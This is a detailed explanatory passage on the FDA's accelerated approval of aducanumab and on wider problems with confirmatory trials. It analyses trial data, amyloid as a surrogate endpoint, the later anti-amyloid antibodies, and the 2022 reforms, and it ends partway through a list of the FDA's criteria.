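Biogen then ran two larger trials with identical designs, EMERGE and ENGAGE. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 3,285 people took part at 348 sites in 20 countries. All had amyloid plaques, confirmed by scans, and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The investigators randomly assigned them to infusions of a placebo, a low dose of aducanumab or a high dose every four weeks for 76 weeks.

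The main endpoint was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well. The clinician then rates six areas, including memory, judgement and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), for a total of 0 to 18. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points over 78 weeks, and made the trials large enough to detect a drug that reduced this decline by half a point.

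Partway through the trials, Biogen raised the target dose for patients in the high-dose groups who carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that makes Alzheimer's disease more likely. About two-thirds of participants were carriers. EMERGE started a month later than ENGAGE and enrolled more of its patients after the change, so more of its patients could receive the full dose.

The protocol also provided for an interim check, so that patients would not keep taking a drug that was unlikely to work. Statisticians calculated the conditional power, which is the probability that the final result would show a significant benefit, given the results so far. The trials would count as futile if this was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians pooled the two trials, because they expected a drug to have similar effects in two identical trials. But in the data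 up to December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. With the trials pooled, the conditional power fell below the limit, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

If the statisticians had used each trial's own data, the conditional power for the high dose would have been 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, and the rule would not have stopped either trial. Biogen then analysed all the data collected before the announcement, which had 65% more observations than the interim check had used.

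| High dose compared with placebo, week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in CDR-SB (negative is better) | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Decline | 22% slower | 2% faster |
| Amyloid removed, in centiloids | 64.2 | 53.5 |
| Patients whose amyloid fell below the threshold for a positive scan | 48% | 31% |

In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points on the CDR-SB and patients on placebo by 1.74, a difference equal to about four months of decline. The high dose also did significantly better than placebo on all three secondary measures in EMERGE, but on none of them in ENGAGE. The low dose removed less amyloid than the high dose, and removed similar amounts in the two trials. Patients on the low dose worsened slightly less on the CDR-SB than patients on placebo in both trials, but neither difference was statistically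 significant.

ENGAGE casts doubt on amyloid removal as a surrogate. The high dose removed 83% as much amyloid in ENGAGE as in EMERGE. If the benefit were proportional to the amyloid removed, it should have been about 0.33 points in ENGAGE, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. But the EMERGE result may have been too high by chance. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.39, so aducanumab may have had a small effect or none.

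Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, consider a false positive in EMERGE unlikely because the results were consistent across measures and subgroups. But those results all come from the same patients, so an unusually fast decline in the placebo group would have affected them all. Biogen attributed ENGAGE's failure to lower exposure to the full dose and to a few patients in the high-dose group who declined extremely fast. Both explanations are plausible, but Biogen found them only after seeing the results.

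The drug's main side effect was brain swelling, which appeared on scans of about 35% of high-dose patients in each trial. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but about 1.5% of all high-dose patients had a serious episode of swelling or bleeding.

### The advisory committee's votes

At a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, showed the newer results to Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. The agency and the company agreed in June to analyse the data together. The committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the next year, but nobody knows the full number because the FDA did not keep a complete record. Biogen applied for approval in July 2020.

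The FDA presented the application to a committee of outside experts on 6 November 2020. Normally the agency and the company each write a briefing document for such a meeting, but for aducanumab they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted that the drug worked, had two or three days to comment on the draft. An internal FDA review later concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate when the agency's own offices disagreed, although it found nothing improper in the agency's earlier collaboration with Biogen.

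The 11 voting members answered four questions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the watchdog of the FDA's parent department, gives the counts:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, by itself, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
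| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, is EMERGE primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The members were most favourable about aducanumab's effect on amyloid. But nobody asked them whether that effect was likely to help patients, and Dunn told them the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the trials, recommended against approval. According to Fierce Biotech, he argued that the whole pattern of results could be explained by a placebo group that had worsened by chance after Biogen raised the dose. Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that Massie was comparing subsets of patients, and that the difference between drug and placebo had been about the same before and after the dose change. Stein's reply answers part of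 Massie's objection, but it also weakens Biogen's explanation for ENGAGE, because the difference should have grown if the higher dose had mattered much.

### The turn to a surrogate

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether to approve aducanumab. The clinical lead in the neuroscience office and the clinical pharmacologists favoured regular approval, while the Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval. An internal council that advises on difficult decisions considered the application in March and April 2021, and at its second meeting, on 7 April, its experts viewed the application unfavourably. According to the agency's leaders, substantive discussion of accelerated approval began only after that meeting. Staff had listed it as one of several options in June 2019 but had not presented it to the council.

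On 26 April senior officials met to consider the new plan. The heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres supported it. Sylva Collins, who directed the Office of Biostatistics, objected that the evidence was insufficient for any type of approval. Two days later the FDA told Biogen about the plan. On 7 June 2021, without consulting the advisory committee again, it approved aducanumab because the drug reduced amyloid plaques. Three members of the committee resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

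The FDA based its case for the surrogate partly on EMERGE, in which patients had lost amyloid and declined more slowly. It also cited early trials of two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, that had linked amyloid removal to slower decline. The donanemab results had come out after the advisory committee met. The FDA also argued that patients had no treatment that slowed this fatal disease, and that accelerated approval would let them take the drug while Biogen ran a confirmatory trial.

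In a published reply summarised by Alzforum, seven members of the advisory committee, led by Caleb Alexander of Johns Hopkins, pointed out that an FDA statistical review had found no correlation between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' thinking or functioning. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation between patients would show that amyloid changes track symptom changes in individuals (individual-level surrogacy), whereas the FDA needed to know whether drugs that remove more amyloid produce a larger benefit. Symptom scores also vary so much between patients that a real relationship could be hard to see.

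A better argument against the approval is that completed outcome trials should count for more than a surrogate. Regulators accept surrogates because outcomes take too long to measure, but investigators had already measured the outcome in two large trials of aducanumab. In one of them, patients lost most of the expected amount of amyloid without benefiting. Stein himself acknowledged that the case "veers" from the usual use of accelerated approval. The FDA could treat amyloid as a good predictor only if it gave EMERGE more weight than ENGAGE, which its advisers had just declined to do. The agency had also written in its 2018 guidance, which was still in force, that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.

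The lecanemab and donanemab results gave the FDA some independent evidence, and two conflicting trials that stopped early do not prove that a drug doesn't work. The conflicting results were a good reason to run a third trial. Accelerated approval required one, but the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it.

### The price and Medicare's response

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. In internal documents that the committees obtained, it estimated peak revenue of $18 billion a year and a possible cost of $12 billion in a single year to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The FDA had approved the drug for "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", without limiting it to the early stages that Biogen had studied. FDA staff had suggested this broad wording, and Biogen accepted it, although some of its managers worried that it would damage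 the company's credibility. A month after the approval, when doctors objected, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the wording.

Few patients received the drug. Several major hospitals and insurers refused to provide or cover it, and Biogen earned $3 million from it in 2021, before cutting the price to $28,200. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected more than 85% of its patients to be on Medicare, and within a month it was dismantling most of its sales operation.

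In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end ENVISION, the confirmatory trial. *OIG Report Seeks Better Oversight, Records for FDA's Accelerated Approvals* (Caffrey, 2025) notes that patients had alternatives by then. The FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw the approval, and ENVISION ended before it could resolve the conflicting results of EMERGE and ENGAGE.

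### Was aducanumab an exception?

The congressional staff recommended that the FDA keep records of its meetings with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. But they had investigated only one drug, so their report could not show whether other accelerated approvals had similar problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General had announced a broader review in August 2021, two months after aducanumab's approval. The review examined 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021.

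It found concerns about aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. For all three, the FDA's own reviewers or its advisory committee had doubted the evidence. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the agency had also relied on analyses that the companies had not originally planned. The other 21 approvals raised no such concerns, which Axios (2025) took as a sign that the problems do not affect the whole programme.

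That seems right as far as procedure goes. The inspectors deliberately chose 10 of the 24 drugs, including aducanumab, because people they interviewed had raised concerns about them, so the true share of troubled approvals is probably lower than three in 24. But only 14 drugs were chosen at random, and even if all 14 had gone through smoothly, the share could still be almost one in five. The inspectors also did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were correct, so an approval based on a poor surrogate could still pass their review.

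They recommended that the FDA define the circumstances in which a drug must go to its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that Congress created in 2022. The FDA rejected this recommendation but agreed to keep better records of its meetings.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

Trials of later antibodies tested whether removing amyloid helps patients, which ENVISION did not do. The confirmatory trial of Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab, with 1,795 patients, reported a clinical benefit in September 2022. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for removing amyloid in January 2023 and converted it to regular approval that July. Eli Lilly's donanemab received regular approval in July 2024, also after a large trial with a clinical endpoint.

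*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) collects the results for each antibody. The donanemab figures here are for patients with low or medium levels of tau.

| Drug and trial | Amyloid removed compared with placebo, in centiloids | Difference in CDR-SB (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 88.2 | −0.67 (−0.95 to −0.40) |
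| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 59.1 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64.2 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 53.5 | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |

The newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, both slowed decline, and the one that removed more amyloid had the larger effect, but the benefits are small. Clinicians score most areas of the CDR-SB in steps of half a point or one point, so the average benefit from lecanemab is less than one step in one of the six areas. Santos and da Silva consider both drugs' effects too small to be clinically important. In these trials, scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24.0% of those on donanemab.

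The results for a fourth antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, are harder to interpret. In two trials it removed 66 and 56 centiloids in just over two years, about as much as lecanemab removed in 18 months, yet neither trial found a significant clinical benefit. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* describes gantenerumab as removing plaque well but still failing. Chen and colleagues reply that the two trials combined show a statistically significant benefit, and that its size fits the amount of amyloid removed. Gantenerumab may also have worked too slowly, since only about 27% of patients ended up below the threshold for a positive scan.

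### How much benefit per unit of amyloid?

Researchers can use such differences between trials to estimate how much patients gain from each unit of amyloid that a drug removes. The method is called instrumental-variable analysis. It starts from random assignment, which determines who receives the drug and therefore who loses amyloid. If the drug affects symptoms only by removing amyloid, then in each trial:

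benefit per centiloid = effect on symptoms ÷ centiloids removed

For lecanemab, this ratio is 0.45 ÷ 59.1, or about 0.08 points on the CDR-SB for every 10 centiloids. The figure for donanemab is almost the same. EMERGE gives 0.06, and ENGAGE gives slightly less than zero. Analysts then combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

In 2021 Sarah Ackley and colleagues published an analysis of this kind of 14 trials, and concluded that removing amyloid did not substantially improve cognition. Critics of the newer drugs still cite it, but Santos and da Silva point out that its data ended in April 2020, before the large lecanemab and donanemab trials. When Ackley's group added those trials and the gantenerumab ones, they estimated a benefit of about 0.06 points for every 10 centiloids of amyloid removed, and judged a large benefit implausible.

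Another team, which included researchers from one of the manufacturers, corrected errors in the 2021 data, added newer trials and found a statistically significant benefit. They estimated a benefit of 0.09 points for each 0.1-unit fall in amyloid on an older scale. That is about 0.04 points for every 10 centiloids, using the ratio between the two scales in EMERGE. This is slightly smaller than the sceptics' estimate, so the two groups disagree more about how to describe the benefit than about its size.

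These figures imply a limit on what amyloid removal can achieve in the early years of treatment. A typical patient with mild to moderate dementia has about 100 centiloids of amyloid. At 0.06 points for every 10 centiloids removed, removing all of it would slow decline by only 0.6 points over a trial of about 18 months. A drug could do somewhat better if it removed plaque faster, or if patients took it earlier or for longer.

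The method cannot show that amyloid is a valid surrogate, because it assumes that the drug's whole effect passes through amyloid, as Prentice's last criterion requires. Brain swelling might worsen some patients' symptoms and make amyloid removal look less useful than it is. It could also bias the results in the drug's favor if patients who learn about their swelling guess that they are on the drug and report feeling better. The clinicians who scored patients in EMERGE and ENGAGE did not know who had swelling, but part of the CDR-SB score comes from interviews with patients and their families. Antibodies may also bind small, soluble forms of amyloid that PET scans do not detect.

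Chen and colleagues, including Geert Molenberghs, who helped develop trial-level validation, prefer to compare treatment effects across trials directly. They cite a rank correlation of 0.78 between the effect on amyloid and the effect on the CDR-SB across the dose groups of the newer antibodies. The correlation rises to 0.84 without the high-dose group from ENGAGE. The lower figure is safer to use because ENGAGE was a properly randomised trial, and leaving out the result that most contradicts a surrogate nearly always makes the surrogate look better. Even 0.78 comes from a handful of drugs, and several of the dose groups share a placebo group, so their results are not independent.

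### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a much less favourable assessment. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) covered 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. At 18 months, the antibodies slowed the worsening of dementia on the CDR-SB by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24), or about 0.29 points. On a separate test of memory and thinking, the benefit was 0.11 standard deviations. Nonino and colleagues called both effects trivial. They concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring clinically meaningful benefits and that researchers should look for drugs that work in other ways.

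Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a summary for the public, adds that 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies had brain swelling, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Deaths and other serious side effects were no more common than with placebo. Most trials did not report separately how many people had symptoms from the swelling, so it is hard for patients to judge how much the swelling matters.

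Many Alzheimer's researchers objected within days, mostly to the decision to pool all seven antibodies. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), the review included 12 trials of drugs that had missed their main endpoints, 3 of aducanumab, and only 2 of drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said averaging failed drugs with successful ones inevitably makes the best ones look weaker.

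The objection is correct, but it affects the review's two conclusions differently. The pooled average is a poor guide for a patient considering donanemab, whose effect on the CDR-SB was more than twice as large. But trials of the newer drugs also found small effects. Santos and da Silva cite a meta-analysis of only lecanemab and aducanumab that found a benefit of 0.14 standard deviations on the CDR-SB, hardly more than the 0.12 for all the antibodies. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, said that the benefits in individual trials were generally around 2% of the scales' range. So the review would not have found a large benefit even if it had left out the failed drugs.

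But a pooled average cannot support the conclusion about amyloid removal. Solanezumab and crenezumab hardly changed patients' plaques, and bapineuzumab only stopped more from building up, so their failure is almost no evidence about what happens when a drug does clear plaque. These trials would be useful in a trial-level analysis as data points with little amyloid removal and little benefit to patients. Averaging them with the others discards the variation in amyloid removal that could have been used to test the surrogate. Nonino and colleagues would have had a much stronger argument that clearing plaque brings only small benefits if they had relied on the lecanemab and donanemab trials alone.

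Whether small benefits matter also depends on what happens after 18 months, when most of the trials ended. If the drugs keep slowing the disease, the gap between treated and untreated patients should widen. Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK said newer data suggest modest benefits that last beyond 18 months. But such follow-up studies generally no longer have a placebo group for comparison.

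The trials so far suggest that amyloid removal is a plausible but weak surrogate for clinical benefit. Drugs that remove a lot of plaque have usually slowed decline slightly, so the FDA's judgement that amyloid was "reasonably likely" to predict some benefit looks better now than it did in June 2021. But ENGAGE shows that removing 50 or 60 centiloids does not reliably produce a benefit, and a scan cannot show whether a benefit is large enough for a patient to notice or to justify the risk of swelling. The results for other drugs also don't show that aducanumab itself worked. The FDA has not treated amyloid as a validated surrogate, since it granted lecanemab and donanemab regular approval only after trials that measured symptoms.

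Researchers could test the surrogate much better with individual patient data from all the antibody trials, as the SABRE group did for bone density. In *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*, Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025) write that restricted access to such data has hindered this work. They analysed newly available data on 815 people, but these came from a trial of solanezumab, which does not remove plaque.

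## Why are confirmatory trials late, unfinished or unable to settle the question?

Biogen ended ENVISION, aducanumab's confirmatory trial, before it could show whether the drug worked. Most companies finish the trials they promise in return for accelerated approval, but often late. Many finished trials measure another surrogate, so doctors can remain unsure whether a drug helps patients even after the FDA grants it regular approval.

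### How many trials are late

The most widely quoted figures come from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a September 2022 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Of the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre had granted by the end of 2021, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date by May 2022. These 35 were about 20 months overdue on average, according to Medical Economics, and four had trials that were between five and almost twelve years overdue.

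Thirty-five is a third of the approvals with unfinished trials and an eighth of all approvals, but neither fraction measures how often companies miss their deadlines. Both leave out trials that were finished late, and many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers approvals from January 2012 to July 2021 and includes only trials that were complete or due by September 2021. Of these 100 trials, 54 were late, and half of those had since met the FDA's requirement, typically a year after the deadline. Cancer trials were late less often (39 of 84) than other trials (15 of 16), though 14 of those 16 were for blood disorders.

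The drug industry's own count looks much better, partly because it accepts revised deadlines. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues at the drug company Amgen, found 107 approvals still awaiting confirmation, of which 77 were less than 3.2 years old. It classed 22 of the other 30 as on time, but 12 of these were on time only by a later deadline the company had agreed with the FDA. Some of the extensions were reasonable, since the pandemic had disrupted three of the trials, but patients deciding whether to take a drug have to wait just as long for the answer whether or not the delay is justified.

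Beakes-Read and colleagues also report that half of all accelerated approvals (139 of 278) had converted to regular approval, in a median time of 3.2 years. The median covers only the drugs that converted, so about 70 of the 278, or a quarter, had converted within 3.2 years. Even without the 77 recent approvals, the share is only about a third. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, from Friends of Cancer Research, reports that by the end of 2024, 189 of 344 approvals had converted, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 45, and 110 were still waiting, most of them less than five years old.

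Cancer drugs seem to be converting from accelerated to full approval faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. But recent figures can be too low because slow drugs have not had time to convert. Suppose the FDA approves two drugs every year, one of which converts after two years and the other after six, so the true average is four years. By the end of 2024, the drugs approved since 2014 would include nine quick conversions and only five slow ones, for an average of 3.4 years.

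*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving every drug the same three years to convert. Seven of the 16 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2012–14 converted in that time, compared with 9 of the 22 from 2015–17. This shows no improvement, although the numbers are small and most but not all of the drugs were for cancer. But Friends of Cancer Research found that companies have recently been planning to finish their trials sooner, and planned dates do not depend on which drugs have converted so far. The improvement in cancer is probably real but smaller than the difference between the two medians.

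### Why trials stall

Recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial becomes much harder once the drug is on sale. Before approval, joining a trial may be a patient's only way to get the drug. Afterwards, she can ask her doctor for it, so she has little reason to accept a 50% chance of receiving a placebo or an older treatment. Patients already in the trial may leave for the same reason.

Companies can reduce this problem by testing the drug at an earlier stage of the disease, where the FDA has not yet approved it. But such a trial does not directly show whether the drug helps the sicker patients who are already taking it. Patients with early disease also live longer, so any effect on survival takes longer to appear.

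The slowest trials tend to have several problems at once. In 2009 the FDA granted accelerated approval to pralatrexate for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that no confirmatory trial was under way at the time, and that recruitment became harder as pralatrexate became part of standard care. The company had also not worked out what dose to use with other drugs. The drug got a new owner in 2019, which has agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval. According to BioPharma Dive, the inspectors found that changes in standard care and in drug ownership were among the main causes of delay.

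Companies cannot control every delay. In four of the twelve cases where Beakes-Read and colleagues found revised dates, patients' cancers were growing more slowly than the investigators had expected, so the trials needed more time to record enough events. Two other trials depended on studies that were late. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* notes that timing also varied by disease, with HIV drugs usually reaching a final decision sooner than cancer drugs, and cancer drugs sooner than drugs for other diseases.

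Delay can also be profitable, because a company earns money from the drug as soon as it receives accelerated approval. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs whose trials the inspectors found overdue. If a trial is going to fail, each year of delay gives the company another year of sales. If it is going to succeed, each year of delay costs the company the extra sales that regular approval would bring. Leaving aside the cost of the trial, delay pays when:

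chance of failure × current sales > chance of success × extra sales after conversion

Among the drugs in Skydel and colleagues' study that converted to regular approval, median annual spending by Medicare and Medicaid was $35 million before conversion and $199 million after it. Conversion may not explain the whole increase, because sales of a new drug usually grow anyway and the FDA had also approved 17 of these 22 drugs for further indications. If conversion did cause the whole increase, delay would be profitable only for a drug with more than an 82% chance of failure in its confirmatory trial. If conversion raised sales by only 10%, delay would be profitable for any drug with more than a 9% chance of failure. So companies may have very different incentives, depending on how much doctors and insurers care about a drug's approval status.

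*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this incentive. Cancer drugs that prolonged life in their confirmatory trials converted to full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Tibau and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a warning sign, which seems sensible. But the pattern does not show that companies were stalling. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer deaths than detecting a small one, so a trial of a better drug can finish sooner even if every company works equally hard.

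### Elamipretide and the voucher

A small company may want to run a confirmatory trial but be unable to afford it. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart muscle and affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the company applied for regular approval in 2021, although the FDA had warned that its evidence was inadequate. Elamipretide had shown no benefit in the randomised part of the main trial. The company relied instead on a later period in which all the patients knowingly took the drug, and compared them with untreated patients from the past.

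The FDA refused to review the application and recommended a new trial. Stealth applied again in 2024 with more results from patients who knew they were taking the drug. In May 2025 the FDA rejected that application but suggested that the company seek accelerated approval based on a surrogate, the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee. Stealth's chief executive complained that month that the FDA already had the muscle data. The company laid off 30% of its staff, reapplied in August and received accelerated approval in September.

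Stealth planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a priority review voucher that it would earn through the approval. Larger companies buy these vouchers to get a faster FDA review for a different drug. Stealth therefore needed the approval before it could pay for the trial, but the FDA's new policy was that a trial should be under way before approval. The agency let the company wait until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

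The FDA probably had no other way to make elamipretide available and still get a trial. But under this arrangement, Stealth has to recruit from a tiny group of patients who can now get the drug without joining a trial. Even if every American with Barth syndrome enrolled, each group would have only about 75 patients.

### Weak enforcement

FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) points out that the FDA has had the power to withdraw a drug for lack of diligence since the original rule. But withdrawal is a drastic response to a late trial, because it would deprive seriously ill people of a drug that may work. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that companies faced few consequences for being late.

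The deadlines were also often generous, so companies that could finish early had no urgent reason to do so. Skydel and colleagues found that the FDA had allowed companies a median of 49 months to complete their trials, whereas the trials that had finished by 2020 took a median of 16 months after approval. This comparison overstates how much spare time companies had, because it leaves out slow trials that were still running.

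### Confirming one surrogate with another

Even a trial that finishes on time may not measure whether patients live longer or feel better. Four studies have examined this for different sets of approvals. Skydel and colleagues looked up the main endpoint of every confirmatory trial the FDA required for a group of new drugs. Tibau and colleagues checked whether the labels of cancer drugs converted to regular approval reported a survival gain. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed cancer approvals for more than five years to see whether trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life. *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (AJMC, 2025) reports a later study by the same researchers, which covered 50 products for diseases other than cancer.

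| Study | Approvals counted | Confirmatory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skydel and colleagues | 38 new drugs, approved 2012–17 | 13 had a trial with a clinical endpoint, 23 had only surrogates, 2 had no trial the researchers could find |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 cancer indications that converted, approved 1992–2022 | 34 showed a survival gain |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 cancer indications, approved 2013–17 | 20 showed a clinical benefit |
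| AJMC | 19 non-cancer products that converted, approved 2013–24 | 9 relied on clinical endpoints, 10 on surrogates |

The one-third figure from Tibau and colleagues covers only accelerated approvals that converted to regular approval, so it leaves out 30 indications that companies or the FDA withdrew. If none of those prolonged life, the share falls from 33% to about 26%. A drug whose label shows no survival gain may still prolong life, because the trial may have been too short or too small to detect the effect. Quality of life could have shown a benefit sooner, but only 35 of the 102 trials had reported it, and 14 of those 35 found an improvement.

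A confirmatory trial can be useful even if it measures another surrogate. HIV drugs moved from accelerated to regular approval after trials showed that they suppressed the virus for longer, which was reasonable because trials had linked lasting suppression to less disease. A cancer drug may receive accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours in a single group of patients, and regular approval because it delays progression in a large randomised trial. The second trial gives much better evidence that the drug slows the cancer, but in most solid tumours it does not show that patients will live longer.

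Some confirmations add even less because they rely on the same endpoint as the original approval, as seven of the 19 non-cancer conversions did. Such a trial can show that the effect on the surrogate is real, or that it lasts, but not whether the surrogate predicts a benefit. Skydel and colleagues also found one drug that converted although its confirmatory trial had found no benefit, and two that converted without any reported results. Doctors often cannot check the results themselves because many are unpublished. Of 86 confirmatory trials that the FDA required for non-cancer drugs between 1992 and 2018, only 56 had published results, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*.

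If trials haven't shown that a drug has a clinical benefit by the time the FDA converts its accelerated approval to a regular one, they may never do so. Ian Liu, who led both the cancer and the non-cancer study, says in Craven (2025, *Study*) that the FDA can no longer ask for clinical trials after conversion. The company has little reason to run one voluntarily, since the result might be negative. Liu therefore thinks nearly all confirmatory trials should have a main endpoint that measures clinical benefit.

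### Do crossover and later treatments hide a benefit?

Defenders of the programme reply that many cancer drugs prolong life, but that trials cannot easily show it. Investigators often let patients in the control group cross over to the new drug once their cancer grows, because withholding a promising treatment from dying patients seems wrong. The trial then compares early treatment with later treatment instead of with no treatment.

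Suppose patients live for an average of 12 months without a drug and 16 months with it. If half the control patients cross over to the drug and gain 3 months each, the control group's average rises to 13.5 months. The measured gain shrinks from 4 months to 2.5, although the drug works just as well. The hazard ratio, estimated roughly from these averages, rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so investigators need about 1,090 deaths instead of about 380 to detect the difference. A trial planned for 380 deaths would probably find no significant difference.

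Other effective treatments given after progression can dilute the difference in survival in the same way. Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that some trials of targeted drugs included patients whose tumours lacked the target, and that many trials were too small to measure survival. These are good reasons not to count every drug without a proven survival gain as a failure.

Similar survival after crossover does not show that a drug works, because a useless drug would also produce similar survival in the two groups, with or without crossover. Statisticians can estimate what survival would have been without crossover, but only by making assumptions about how the drug affects patients who switch. Crossover is also a poor explanation for missing quality-of-life results, because investigators can compare how patients feel before their cancer grows, while both groups are still on their original treatments.

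Survival data are also needed to rule out harm. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that some cancer drugs have delayed progression but shortened lives, most often when the delay was small or the drug was very toxic. Crossover in a trial may hide this kind of harm as well as a benefit.

Accelerated approval makes crossover more likely, since patients in the control group can then get the drug from their own doctors even if the trial's rules forbid it. Investigators can limit this by starting enrolment, and if possible completing it, before the drug goes on sale.

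### The 2022 reform

Congress tried to get confirmatory trials started earlier with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The act lets the FDA require a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a specified time afterwards. The agency can also set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

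There was already evidence that starting a confirmatory trial early is associated with a faster result. In Tibau and colleagues' study of 102 cancer indications that converted to regular approval, 81 had a confirmatory trial running at the time of accelerated approval. These converted after a median of 2.78 years, compared with 5.59 years for the other 21. The early start may not explain the whole difference, because companies with more money or better drugs are probably more likely to start early. But it explains some of it, since a four-year trial that begins two years before approval will finish two years after it.

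The FDA had not explained what it meant for a confirmatory trial to be "under way" when it began to enforce that requirement. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, who then led the agency's cancer centre, said he would not grant accelerated approval without an ongoing trial, even to a drug that looked safe and effective. In March 2024 the agency rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials. In BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*, a Regeneron executive complains that companies did not know what the standard was.

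Congress had ordered the FDA to publish guidance on several parts of the reform by the end of June 2024, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The agency missed that date and issued a general draft in December. The definition followed in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The agency generally intends to count a trial as under way if it meets three tests:

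- The trial has a target completion date that is consistent with diligent and timely work.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
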